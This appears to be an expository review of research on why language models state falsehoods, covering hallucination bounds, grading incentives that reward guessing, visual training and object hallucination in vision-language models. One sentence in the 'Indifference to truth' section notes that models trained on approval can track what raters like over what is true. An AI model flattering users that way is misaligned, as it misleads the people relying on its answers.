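| Images or other sensor input | Recognising what is in view | Calibrated measurement, effects of an action |
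| Feedback from actions or experts | Tasks where failures show up promptly and have a clear cause | Tasks with rare or vague feedback |

He also expects text-only models to preserve the general patterns of a literature better than its details. A model might describe a legal doctrine correctly and then invent the case that established it. Readers would use quotations, reference numbers and lists of authors to check the claim, so errors in them are especially harmful. Retrieval should also be especially effective against these errors, because it supplies the missing record.

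Reynolds proposes a clinical test of the theory. Researchers would give a system either document retrieval or a measurement tool, then ask it some questions that depend on records, such as what a guideline recommends for adults with high blood pressure, and others that depend on a patient's present state, such as what the patient's blood pressure is now. Retrieval should help mainly with the questions about records, and the measurement tool mainly with those about the patient. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against the theory. Reynolds has tried his method of analysis on simulated data but reports no results from real systems.

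Even a clean result would not rule out a simpler explanation. A guideline contains information about the guideline, and a blood pressure reading contains information about the patient, so each helps with the questions it is relevant to. Reynolds concedes that this explanation requires no theory of routes. But he points out that it can fit any result after the fact if "information" includes everything the system manages to use, however it came to use it.

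Reynolds's answer is to write down both theories in advance and test which better predicts the results for combinations of tools and tasks that neither was fitted to. One test would compare two checkers that receive the same information and are equally accurate alone, but only one of which comes from the same model family as the system being checked. If only the information supplied matters, they should be equally useful. Reynolds expects more correction from whichever repeats fewer of the system's errors. He accepts that his theory would add no predictive value if a simpler one predicted the results as well.

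Under either theory, a camera is worth installing if the questions are about things it can see. The theories could differ on whether the money would be better spent on a different kind of checker.

### Why true training data can still produce false statements

Reynolds explains why news of the fire can't reach the model. He is less clear about why the model still names a restaurant instead of warning that its information may be out of date. Kalai and colleagues look for the answer in how models are trained and tested.

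They start with an ideal case in which every statement in the pretraining text is true. They prove that a model fitted to this text will still produce false statements wherever true ones are hard to tell from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to mark each item valid or invalid. The language model can take the quiz if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

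err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_quiz is the share of quiz items it gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the probability those statements have in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

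A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is about 0.005. If the model gets 20% of the quiz wrong and δ is 0.01, at least 38% of its statements about birthdays will be false.

The proof relies on true statements that the model rates as unlikely and therefore marks invalid in the quiz. A calibrated model has to give its low-rated statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training text. The true ones are few and each has a low rating, so they can receive only a little of that probability, and the rest goes to false statements.

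A further theorem sets a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. After pretraining, the rate of false statements should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reason is that the share of things seen once estimates how much hasn't been seen at all, not that the model forgets what it saw only once. This way of estimating goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has spotted half the species on her list only once can expect to find many new ones. The exact bound subtracts some correction terms, but with a billion training examples these come to only about one percentage point, apart from δ. National capitals appear many times, so the theorem sets no useful minimum for them, and in practice models rarely get them wrong.

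The mathematics does not depend on the data being text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that images can also be represented as sequences of tokens. A model trained on photographs of strangers labelled with their names would face the same problem with every stranger whose photograph it had never seen.

The result is a limit on pretraining, and later training can get around it. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a system that looks up answers in a checked table and declines all other questions makes no errors. It escapes the bound by being badly calibrated in the sense of δ. So why don't developers train models to say "I don't know" more often?

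### When a guess pays

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". Only a correct answer earns a point under this grading, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores more on average than saying "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold t and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model's chance of being right is c, the average score for answering is

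c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure, the choice looks like this:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

They want each benchmark question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, since the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

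Researchers tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025 to show how grading affects developers' choices. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, compared its two answers to each, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank the safer version lower, as it would for the other three models. When the questions stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score.

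The safeguard removed two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers by using a sign of doubt that was already there, without giving the model any new information about the world. Stating the penalty was less effective by itself because the models were overconfident. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

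### What a sensor changes

Kalai and colleagues argue that better access to facts would still leave a model with some questions it can't answer, however good its search and reasoning are. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

The same reasoning applies to a camera. Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions about whether an electric hotplate is on, and without a camera its best guess is right 60% of the time. Under right-or-wrong grading it always guesses, so it makes 40 false statements. A camera settles 70 of the questions. In the other 30, a pan hides the plate and the assistant's guesses are still right 60% of the time, so it makes 12 false statements.

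Now suppose that developers train the assistant with a penalty of three points for each error, and that it learns never to guess. Without the camera, it says "I can't tell" 100 times, so it makes no false statements but is useless. The camera lets it answer 70 questions correctly, and because of the penalty it says "I can't tell" to the other 30 instead of guessing.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran an experiment with this structure, using retrieved documents where the example has a camera. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with two kinds of reward. The two-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Averaged over four sets of questions, the results were:

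| Training and access | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way reward, no documents | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Two-way reward, documents | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward, no documents | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Three-way reward, documents | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Changing the reward cut false answers by 43 percentage points, and adding documents cut them by 16. For a small Qwen model, the new reward cut false answers from 70.6% to 12.9%, and documents cut them to 50.1%. By this measure, incentives mattered more than access. But only the documents increased the number of correct answers. With the new reward and no documents, Llama was still wrong on about 40% of the questions it chose to answer.

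So the case for incentives is strongest if being truthful means rarely saying anything false, and weaker for a user who also needs to know whether the plate is on. The experiment is also limited as evidence about sensors, because both models are small and a document that discusses the question in words may be easier for a language model to use than a camera frame.

### Indifference to truth

Reynolds contrasts his diagnosis with a blunter one from 2024, when Michael Townsen Hicks and two colleagues at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. An example is a student bluffing through a seminar on a book he hasn't read.

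In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, even when what it says is correct. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say what is true. If it does have intentions, these come from its design, and in their view its designers built it to produce convincing text. They call this indifference "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases where the speaker intends to mislead people about what it is up to. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They also expected little from connecting chatbots to databases, since a chatbot would use the data to make its text more convincing.

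*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, replies that calling ChatGPT's output bullshit misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose concerns were moral. Reynolds objects for a different reason. He thinks the problem is that the relevant facts have no path into what the system writes, and that the remedy is "a route, not a better attitude". A thermometer is usually right even though it doesn't care about the temperature. Indifference also doesn't explain why the same model gets capitals right and birthdays wrong.

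The results from Wei and colleagues suggest that Reynolds dismisses attitude too quickly. Whether or not Llama cares about anything, the two-way reward made it act as though false answers and admissions of ignorance were equally bad. Giving it documents while keeping that reward left nearly half its answers false. Changing the reward, without adding any new source of facts, removed most of the false answers. If "indifference" means that training doesn't distinguish between a bluff and an honest admission, then it is a real fault that developers can fix. Reynolds comes close to this point when he discusses flattery. A model trained on people's approval can closely track what its raters like rather than what is true.

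### The world as an examiner

The best reply for defenders of grounding starts from Kalai and colleagues' remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks". A body lets an AI system learn this the same way. A robot that wrongly guesses that a hotplate is off and puts a plastic bowl on it will melt the bowl, however a benchmark would score the guess. Silver and Sutton make a similar case for rewards that come from the environment. On this view, embodiment is how an agent gets the right incentives, so the two don't compete.

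Penalizing false statements requires an examiner who knows the answer. Some of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use language models as graders, and these may occasionally accept a bluff. Someone grading transcripts in an office can't mark down "the stove is off" without evidence from a person or an instrument that has sensed the stove.

That is true, but the sensor data is needed to grade the model's answers, and the model itself may not need access to it. Developers could score a text-only model's answers against the log of an electric current sensor in a test kitchen. The model would never see the log, but with a suitable penalty for wrong answers, it could learn to say that it can't tell whether a stove is on.

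The melted bowl also penalises an action rather than a statement. If a false report leads to a kitchen fire, the robot learns nothing from it unless someone connects the fire to what it said. Experience doesn't stop people from bluffing, either. The students in Kalai's analogy have bodies and have lived with the consequences of their mistakes for years, but they still make up answers in exams because exams reward it.

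## Whether training on images makes what models say in text more accurate

Training on images might teach a model what a lit burner looks like. Changing how developers grade its answers can't do that, though it can stop the model from bluffing about stoves. If training on images does help, the model should also answer written questions more accurately when no image is provided. Researchers have tested this by questioning models in text before and after developers added vision. The possible gain depends partly on what a model has already learned about the visible world from text.

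### Learning about appearances from words

People who have been blind from birth know a good deal about how things look. seantrott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour various things usually are, and how likely two things of the same kind are to be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with each other about the colours more than blind people did, but the two groups gave much the same answers to the second question. Both thought that natural things like bananas, and artifacts like fire engines, have more consistent colours than trousers, and they gave similar reasons.

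Some blind participants said that polar bears are black, because black absorbs heat in the cold. The inference is sensible, and polar bears do have black skin, but their fur is white. Either seeing a polar bear or reading about its fur would have corrected the mistake. But language doesn't fully make up for a lack of sight. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Kim's group in which blind people had much more trouble than sighted people sorting animals by colour. The paper also points out that blind people can touch and hear, which a text-only model can't.

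Text-only models learn something about colour too. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' internal representations of colour words with CIELAB, a map of colours where distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. The following year, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick looked for similar structure in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *A Failure of Imagination* (2026), Singh, He and Linzen take this work to show that models can learn real perceptual structure from text alone. Othello-GPT similarly recovered the state of a board from lists of moves.

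But a model can contain a useful structure and make little use of it. Singh and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which models read sequences of steps through a hidden network. The models' internal states came to reflect the network's layout, but the models largely failed to use that layout.

### Rating smells and movements

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured where text falls short by asking four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that more than 4,000 people had already used. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, six covered the senses (for example, how much one experiences "flower" by smelling), and five covered movements of parts of the body.

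People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | Trained on | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
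| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short on all eleven scales for the senses and movement. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 and improved most on the scales closely related to vision in people's ratings. This relation to vision accounts for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

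We would expect that if training on images had helped, but GPT-4 is also a later and more capable model, and OpenAI changed much more than whether it was trained on images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of visual training. Gemini was also trained on images and still matched people on none of the eleven scales.

A mismatch in ratings doesn't always lead to false statements. If a model rates the smell of flowers too low, its answer to a user about which flowers smell strongest may still be correct.

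Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that such a mismatch can shrink greatly without any new sensory input. They further trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They compared which words the model and people treated as alike, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation in English to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's pattern for movement improved as well.

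The model may have already learned most of this from text and needed only to learn how to report it, or it may have learned how people use rating scales. The second explanation has some support, because a version that Wu and colleagues trained on questions and answers instead of ratings did no better than the original on five of the eleven scales. Either way, the improvement came from ratings written down by people who have senses, so the model inherited its accuracy from them.

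GPT-4o-mini's results also fit poorly with the view that pictures close the gap. The model accepts images, but before the extra training it did worst on the vision scale, where its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

### The claim that pictures make models more truthful

Tu and colleagues made the bolder claim in 2023 that training on pictures improves truthfulness even on subjects unrelated to how things look. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In the mc2 version, a model receives true and false answers, and its score is the share of probability it assigns to the true ones.

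Their best result came from LLaMA2 7B, a small model from Meta, whose mc2 score rose from 38.9% to 46.0% after training on pictures. That is slightly higher than the 44.6% scored by LLaMA2-chat, which Meta had tuned with more than a million human annotations. The picture training used 80,000 examples, and it would be remarkable if they could do more for truthfulness than Meta's annotations.

The other results were less encouraging. Tu and colleagues used two training methods. Full training can change every number in the language model, whereas low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small add-on. They also scored the models' own written answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. The results for the 7B models were:

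| Model | Method | mc2 before | mc2 after | Written answers before | Written answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Full | 34.1% | 35.8% | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| Vicuna | Full | 47.0% | 35.8% | 45.4% | 29.3% |
| LLaMA2 | Full | 38.9% | 40.2% | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA2 | LoRA | 38.9% | 46.0% | 32.3% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA2-chat | Full | 44.6% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.5% |
| LLaMA2-chat | LoRA | 44.6% | 44.6% | 43.3% | 44.6% |

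Across all ten comparisons, including four with smaller models, scores fall by an average of 0.2 points on mc2 and 1.6 points on written answers. The 7.1-point rise is the largest gain on mc2 and is not typical.

Vicuna is LLaMA with extra training on 125,000 conversations, which had raised its mc2 score by about 13 points. After full training on pictures, the two models had almost identical scores, so this training seems to have erased whatever Vicuna had gained from the conversations. Some of the fall in Vicuna's scores for written answers may only be a change of style, since overlap in wording is a crude measure of truth. But mc2 doesn't depend on style in that way, and Vicuna's mc2 score fell by 11 points.

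As a control, Tu and colleagues also trained on only the text of the 80,000 examples. This produced most of the improvement. Adding the pictures raised scores by about 2.5 more points on average across TruthfulQA and a test of ethical judgment.

They reply that the text describes real pictures, so a model that trains on it still benefits from what the pictures show. That is a fair point about questions like what colour fire engines are, but it is harder to see how a description of a street scene would correct a myth about knuckles. The text could have helped for a reason unrelated to the pictures. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, note that developers often use text-only language models to write the examples in such datasets. If so, a small model may improve by imitating the careful answers of a larger one, which may not have had access to the pictures either.

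### What models lose

Some models also got worse at reading and arithmetic. After full training on images, LLaMA's score on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 75.1% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Its score on school arithmetic fell from 8.0% to 0.9%. LoRA avoided nearly all of this damage, with an average loss of 0.17 points.

Earlier researchers had seen similar losses. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (Amariucai and Warstadt, 2024) describes a comparison of five designs based on BERT, an early text-only model from Google. In nearly all cases, the original BERT did better on language tests than the versions with extra training on pictures. Amariucai and Warstadt suspect that the picture captions caused the losses. BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia, while the new training text consisted of short, formulaic descriptions of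 photos. Training a model on sentences like these in its last weeks can make it lose some of its earlier skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

To avoid it, they trained models from scratch on Wikipedia text and images together, using either 10 million or 100 million words and between zero and 4 million images. The images did little harm and gave no consistent help. With 100 million words, the average score on language understanding was 70.4 without images and 69.1 with 4 million. They could run each combination only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

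Results from other models are mixed. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) mention FLAVA, an early model whose developers reported a gain of about eight points on language tasks, and Molmo, which did worse on general knowledge than the text-only model it was built on. Qin and colleagues think there is more evidence of harm than of help, and report that some developers have argued for freezing the language part during visual training. These losses matter for truthfulness because a model that gets worse at reading a passage will make more false statements about it.

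### Questions about how things look and feel

TruthfulQA may be the wrong test for detecting a benefit from visual training, since most misconceptions have little to do with pictures. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions on which visual training had a better chance of helping, because people can answer them by imagining the situation. Examples include whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, which fruit has the roughest skin, and whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

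They tested 30 models on this task and a second one, including four pairs in which developers had built a vision-language model from a text-only model. All the questions were written text.

| Text-only model | Score | Score of the version with vision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.25% | 41.64% | 3.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.96% | 45.64% | 2.68 |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.36% | 51.00% | 1.64 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.32% | 63.89% | 1.57 |

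The average gain was 2.32 points, but one comparison was uneven because it set the base Qwen2 7B against a vision model that had also been trained to follow instructions. Using the text-only version trained to follow instructions, which scored 47.82%, would raise the average gain to 2.7 points. That is still much less than the roughly 13 points gained by going from the 7B to the 72B version of Qwen2 without any training on images.

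The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04%, compared with 86.00% for people. That model dates from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence of what current models can do. Most models, even ones trained on pictures, did much worse on visual questions than on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 91.63% of the non-visual questions right and only 60.00% of the visual ones.

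Yang and colleagues attribute this to spatial reasoning. Many of the visual questions involve turning, folding or cutting a shape, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. A photo with a caption shows what an object looks like, but seldom what happens when somebody turns it. Extra training on text helped more than vision had. Training GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions raised its score from 58% to 79%, though it remained far behind people on the spatial questions. The same training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models.

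In October 2026, Singh and colleagues reported a cleaner test of whether models use what they have learned about pictures when processing text. Each problem is a short program that draws rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, with the lines in random order. The model has to count each type of shape. With the finished picture, it can tell the shapes apart at once, but from the program alone it has to work out which lines join and at what angles.

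Singh and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with their vision versions. The vision models did well when they were given the picture, but when they were given only the program, they did about as badly as the text-only models, even when they could reason step by step or study worked examples first. Their internal states contained no more information about the shapes than those of the text-only models did. Visual training had not taught them to imagine a picture they weren't given.

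Singh and colleagues took two copies of a vision model and gave one a picture and the other only the program that draws it. They trained the second copy until its internal states resembled those of the first, without mentioning counting. The second copy then counted shapes from text better than before, even in programs with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on no more than four. The gains were modest when the prompt contained worked examples, and this is a single artificial task. Still, the result suggests that pictures can improve what a model says in text if the training aims for that, and that the usual visual training doesn't.

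### Better use of the same knowledge

Qin and colleagues found a larger benefit, but not the one the argument from the senses predicts. They studied knowledge of categories, such as that dogs are mammals. Each question described a scene in writing, such as a dog on a surfboard, and asked whether it contained anything from a given category. To get credit for this example, the model had to say yes to "mammals" and no to each of four wrong categories, such as fruit.

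Qin and colleagues compared seven text-only models with the vision-language models built on them. In six of the seven pairs, the vision model did better, even though the test included no images. They then checked whether the vision models did better because they had more knowledge. When asked directly, for example, whether a cat is an animal or whether it is a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The researchers also compared how the two models in each pair arranged categories internally, and the correlations were 0.95 or higher.

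So visual training had barely changed the information about categories stored in the models, but it had made them better at using that information. In the pair of models that Qin and colleagues studied most closely, the vision model's internal states distinguished more clearly than the other model's between questions with a right category and those with a wrong one.

Training on images may have contributed to this. The vision model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines, than on categories whose members look different, such as animals in general. This link was weaker for the text-only model. But the evidence is correlational, and Qin and colleagues call the investigation preliminary.

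The description contained the answers to these questions, so a wrong answer is an error of faithfulness, not a sign that the model is misinformed about dogs. A model that makes fewer such errors is more truthful when a user gives it a document to work from, but it would be no better at recalling facts that aren't in the document, such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

### Variety without contact with the world

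If visual training mainly improves how models use the information they are given, images may help for reasons unrelated to seeing the world. Two studies from 2026 support this explanation.

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave models long lists of sentences such as "James lives in Tokyo" and asked where one of the people lived. Models with vision did better than the text-only models they came from. On one version of the task, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has vision, scored 76.0%, while the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. The lists were made up, so knowledge of the world could not have helped.

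To find out why, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a similar task. It reads "red circle, green triangle", then "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B", and has to say which item goes with red. There are two ways to solve this:

- **By position:** red is in the first pair, so look for the item whose shape also came from the first pair.
- **By content:** red goes with the circle, and the circle goes with item A.

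Both work on short lists. The small model trained on lists of up to eight shapes and learned to rely on position. On longer lists, its accuracy fell to 37.2%, because it had never needed to track a ninth position.

Buzeta and colleagues then replaced the written descriptions of the shapes with pictures. A red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so position was no longer reliable, and the model switched to using content. It kept doing so when text returned to the training, and its accuracy on the longer written lists rose to 69.5%. To confirm the change, the researchers copied internal states from one problem into another, where the two methods would give different answers, and checked which answer the model gave. Full-sized Qwen models with vision also relied more on content than their text-only counterparts did.

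The pictures helped because they ruled out the shortcut of relying on word position. They were drawings of coloured shapes and contained no information missing from the text. Adding meaningless filler between the words also makes position less reliable, and it raised accuracy to 57.5% without any pictures. The image encoders had learned from photographs, so the experiment involved some contact with the visible world, but facts about that world were no help with the task.

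In *Multimodal View Training* (November 2026), Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues used images only to show printed words. They taught models facts about fictitious authors, such as the occupations of an author's parents. Each question appeared as text, as speech from a synthetic voice, and as an image of the printed words, with the same answer each time. They then tested the model in text with reworded questions. Recall was 42.3% after training on text alone and 57.5% after training on all three forms, although the added forms contained no new facts.

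Their explanation is that a model can learn an answer in two ways. It can connect the answer to the content of the question, which carries over to any rewording, or to surface cues such as the exact words, which may not. Let Π stand for how much change it would take to learn all the training forms from surface cues alone. Let ρ be the share of the original wording's cues that survive in the reworded question. In their simplified model, the fraction of the learning that carries over is

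1 − (1 − ρ)/(1 + Π).

Suppose no cues survive (ρ = 0), and each form's surface cues are as strong as the content and unrelated to those of the other forms. Then Π equals the number of forms. Half of the learning carries over to the new wording with text alone, and three-quarters carries over with three forms, because learning three unrelated sets of surface cues is harder than learning the content once.

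The two studies give similar results when we set pictures beside ways of varying the text:

| Training | Buzeta and colleagues: accuracy on longer lists | Kulshreshtha and colleagues: recall on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 37.2% | 42.3% |
| Varied text (filler, or one paraphrase per question) | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| Text and pictures (and speech, in the second study) | 69.5% | 57.5% |
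| Varied text with the other forms | 83.6% | 73.9% |

Varying the text alone gave roughly 60% of the gain from pictures in the first study and 80% of the gain from the other forms in the second. The combination did best in both, so the other media added something more, but it was not evidence about the world.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues also show that this kind of training reinforces mistakes as well as corrections. In another experiment, they trained a model to replace its original answers with new ones, for example that a place called Ulysses Colles is on the Moon instead of Mars. The model gave the new answer to 61.8% of reworded questions after training on text alone, and to 87.0% after training on all three forms.

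### What before-and-after comparisons leave open

Comparing a text-only model with the vision-language model built on it doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the second model has also had more training, on more text. Tu and colleagues' control suggests that the additional text can account for most of a gain. The text can also hide a real effect of images, and it did if Amariucai and Warstadt are right about captions.

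Visual training may also depend on images less than its name implies. Lee and Hwang measured how much easier it is for a model to predict an answer when it has the real picture rather than a blurred one. The picture helped a great deal with words like "white" and "standing", but hardly at all with "the" and "of". They also found that some questions in LLaVA-1.5's training data can be answered with common sense alone. So a small gain from such training may reflect how little the models used the images rather than how useful images are.

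Most of these comparisons also involve models that had finished training on text before they were trained on images. Harnad would not expect much from them, since he thinks grounding has to be built up from the senses, with language coming later. Amariucai and Warstadt's models did learn from both at once, but they learned from still images from Wikipedia, while Harnad has in mind a robot that senses and acts. They were also trained on only 100 million words, a tiny fraction of what a current model is trained on.

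The method is hard to apply to the strongest models of 2026. It requires versions of the language model from before and after visual training, which is why Singh and colleagues had only a few open families to choose from. The most recent pair in any of these studies is Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, and a model that learns from text and pictures together has no earlier text-only version to compare it with. Outsiders can compare one finished model with another, as Xu and colleagues did, but they can't separate the effect of pictures from the effects of the models' other differences.

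A developer could run a better experiment by training two models on the same text, then training one further on pictures and the other on written descriptions of those pictures. The developer would then ask both models about things neither had read about. If pictures teach a model something that text can't, the model trained on them should make fewer false statements.

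## Whether models with cameras report what is in front of them

A camera above the stove gives a model a live view of the burner, but this helps only if the model bases its answer on what the camera shows. A vision-language model may instead name objects that aren't there, describe the usual scene when the picture shows an unusual one, or describe a picture it never received.

### Counting invented objects

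A measure called CHAIR, from 2018, checks captions for invented objects. It compares the objects in each caption with a list of what the photo really contains. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, give its two formulas:

CHAIR_I = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with an invented object / all captions

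Suppose a model captions one photo "a pan and a kettle on a stove" when there is no kettle, and correctly captions another "a dog on a sofa". One of the five objects it mentions is invented, so CHAIR_I is 20%. One of its two captions includes an invented object, so CHAIR_S is 50%.

A model can score well on CHAIR by writing short captions. Li and colleagues asked several models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description", which is nearly the same request. LLaVA, an open model of the time, wrote captions about 40% longer for the second request, and its CHAIR_S rose from 33% to 63%. InstructBLIP, which had the best scores, also wrote the shortest captions.

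Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE, which asks about one object at a time, for example "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. There are three ways of choosing the absent ones:

- **Random:** any object that isn't in the picture.
- **Popular:** objects that are common in the whole collection of photos.
- **Adversarial:** objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture, such as a kettle when there is a stove.

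Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects for which it answers "yes". Researchers often combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives a respectable-looking F1 of 67%. Some 2023 models came close to this. On the random questions, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 96% of the time and had an F1 of 68% but an accuracy of only 53%.

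POPE is still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a set of questions in which absent objects outnumber present ones three to one, so a model that always answers "yes" would get 25% of them right.

In four models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common objects in the photo collection behind much of the models' visual training. When a photo contained a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. The models seem to add objects that such a scene usually contains, and a robot that does this may plan to pick up a kettle that isn't there. Language priors can't be the only cause, because the models also learned from photos which objects go together.

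### Familiar things with one detail changed

Most photos of kitchens match what people write about kitchens, so a model can often describe one correctly without relying much on the picture. Researchers test what the model relies on by changing the picture so that the usual answer is wrong.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. They tested five leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five answered every question about the original images correctly. The models averaged 17% accuracy on the altered images, and about 76% of their answers there would have been correct for the familiar version.

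Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5. They also tested Moondream-2B, a tiny model that counts by listing the position of each thing it finds.

| Altered images | Average of the five models | GPT-5 | Moondream-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% | 5% | 74% |
| Logos | 6% | 15% | 17% |
| Flags | 9% | 26% | 55% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 85% | 35% |
| Optical illusions (yes or no) | 51% | 48% | 50% |
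| Average over all seven kinds of image | 17% | 31% | 33% |

Moondream's result on animals rules out the explanation that the extra legs are too hard to see. The model has to point to each leg before it gives a total, so its training on dogs has less opportunity to influence the answer.

Vo and colleagues also tested where a model loses information about an extra leg. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones using the internal numbers of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier was right 95% of the time using the image encoder's output and 89% of the time using the language model's last layer. But when asked, the full model said "four" for more than 99% of the five-legged animals. Information about the fifth leg therefore reached the end of the language model but had almost no effect on the answer.

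### What a sound reasoner with weak eyes would say

Ignoring a visible leg can be rational. Suppose one dog in a hundred has five legs, far more than in real life, and the rest have four. A vision system counts the legs correctly 95% of the time, whether there are four or five, and it reports five legs on a particular dog.

Out of 10,000 dogs, 100 have five legs, and the system reports five for 95 of them. The other 9,900 have four legs, and the system wrongly reports five for 495 of those. So it reports five legs 590 times and is right in only 95 cases, or 16%. In terms of odds,

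(1/99) × (0.95/0.05) = 19/99, or a probability of 19/118 ≈ 16%.

A sound reasoner who knows how unreliable this system is should still say that the dog has four legs. Better eyes or a different expectation would change the answer:

| Odds of five legs before looking | Reliability of the eyes | Chance of five legs after seeing five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 95% | 16% |
| 1 to 99 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 to 1 | 95% | 95% |

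This also makes the classifier's success weaker evidence against LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier was trained on images made for the purpose, in which five-legged animals were not rare, so its training did not bias it toward four legs. LLaVA-OneVision was trained on ordinary text and photos, in which nearly every dog has four legs.

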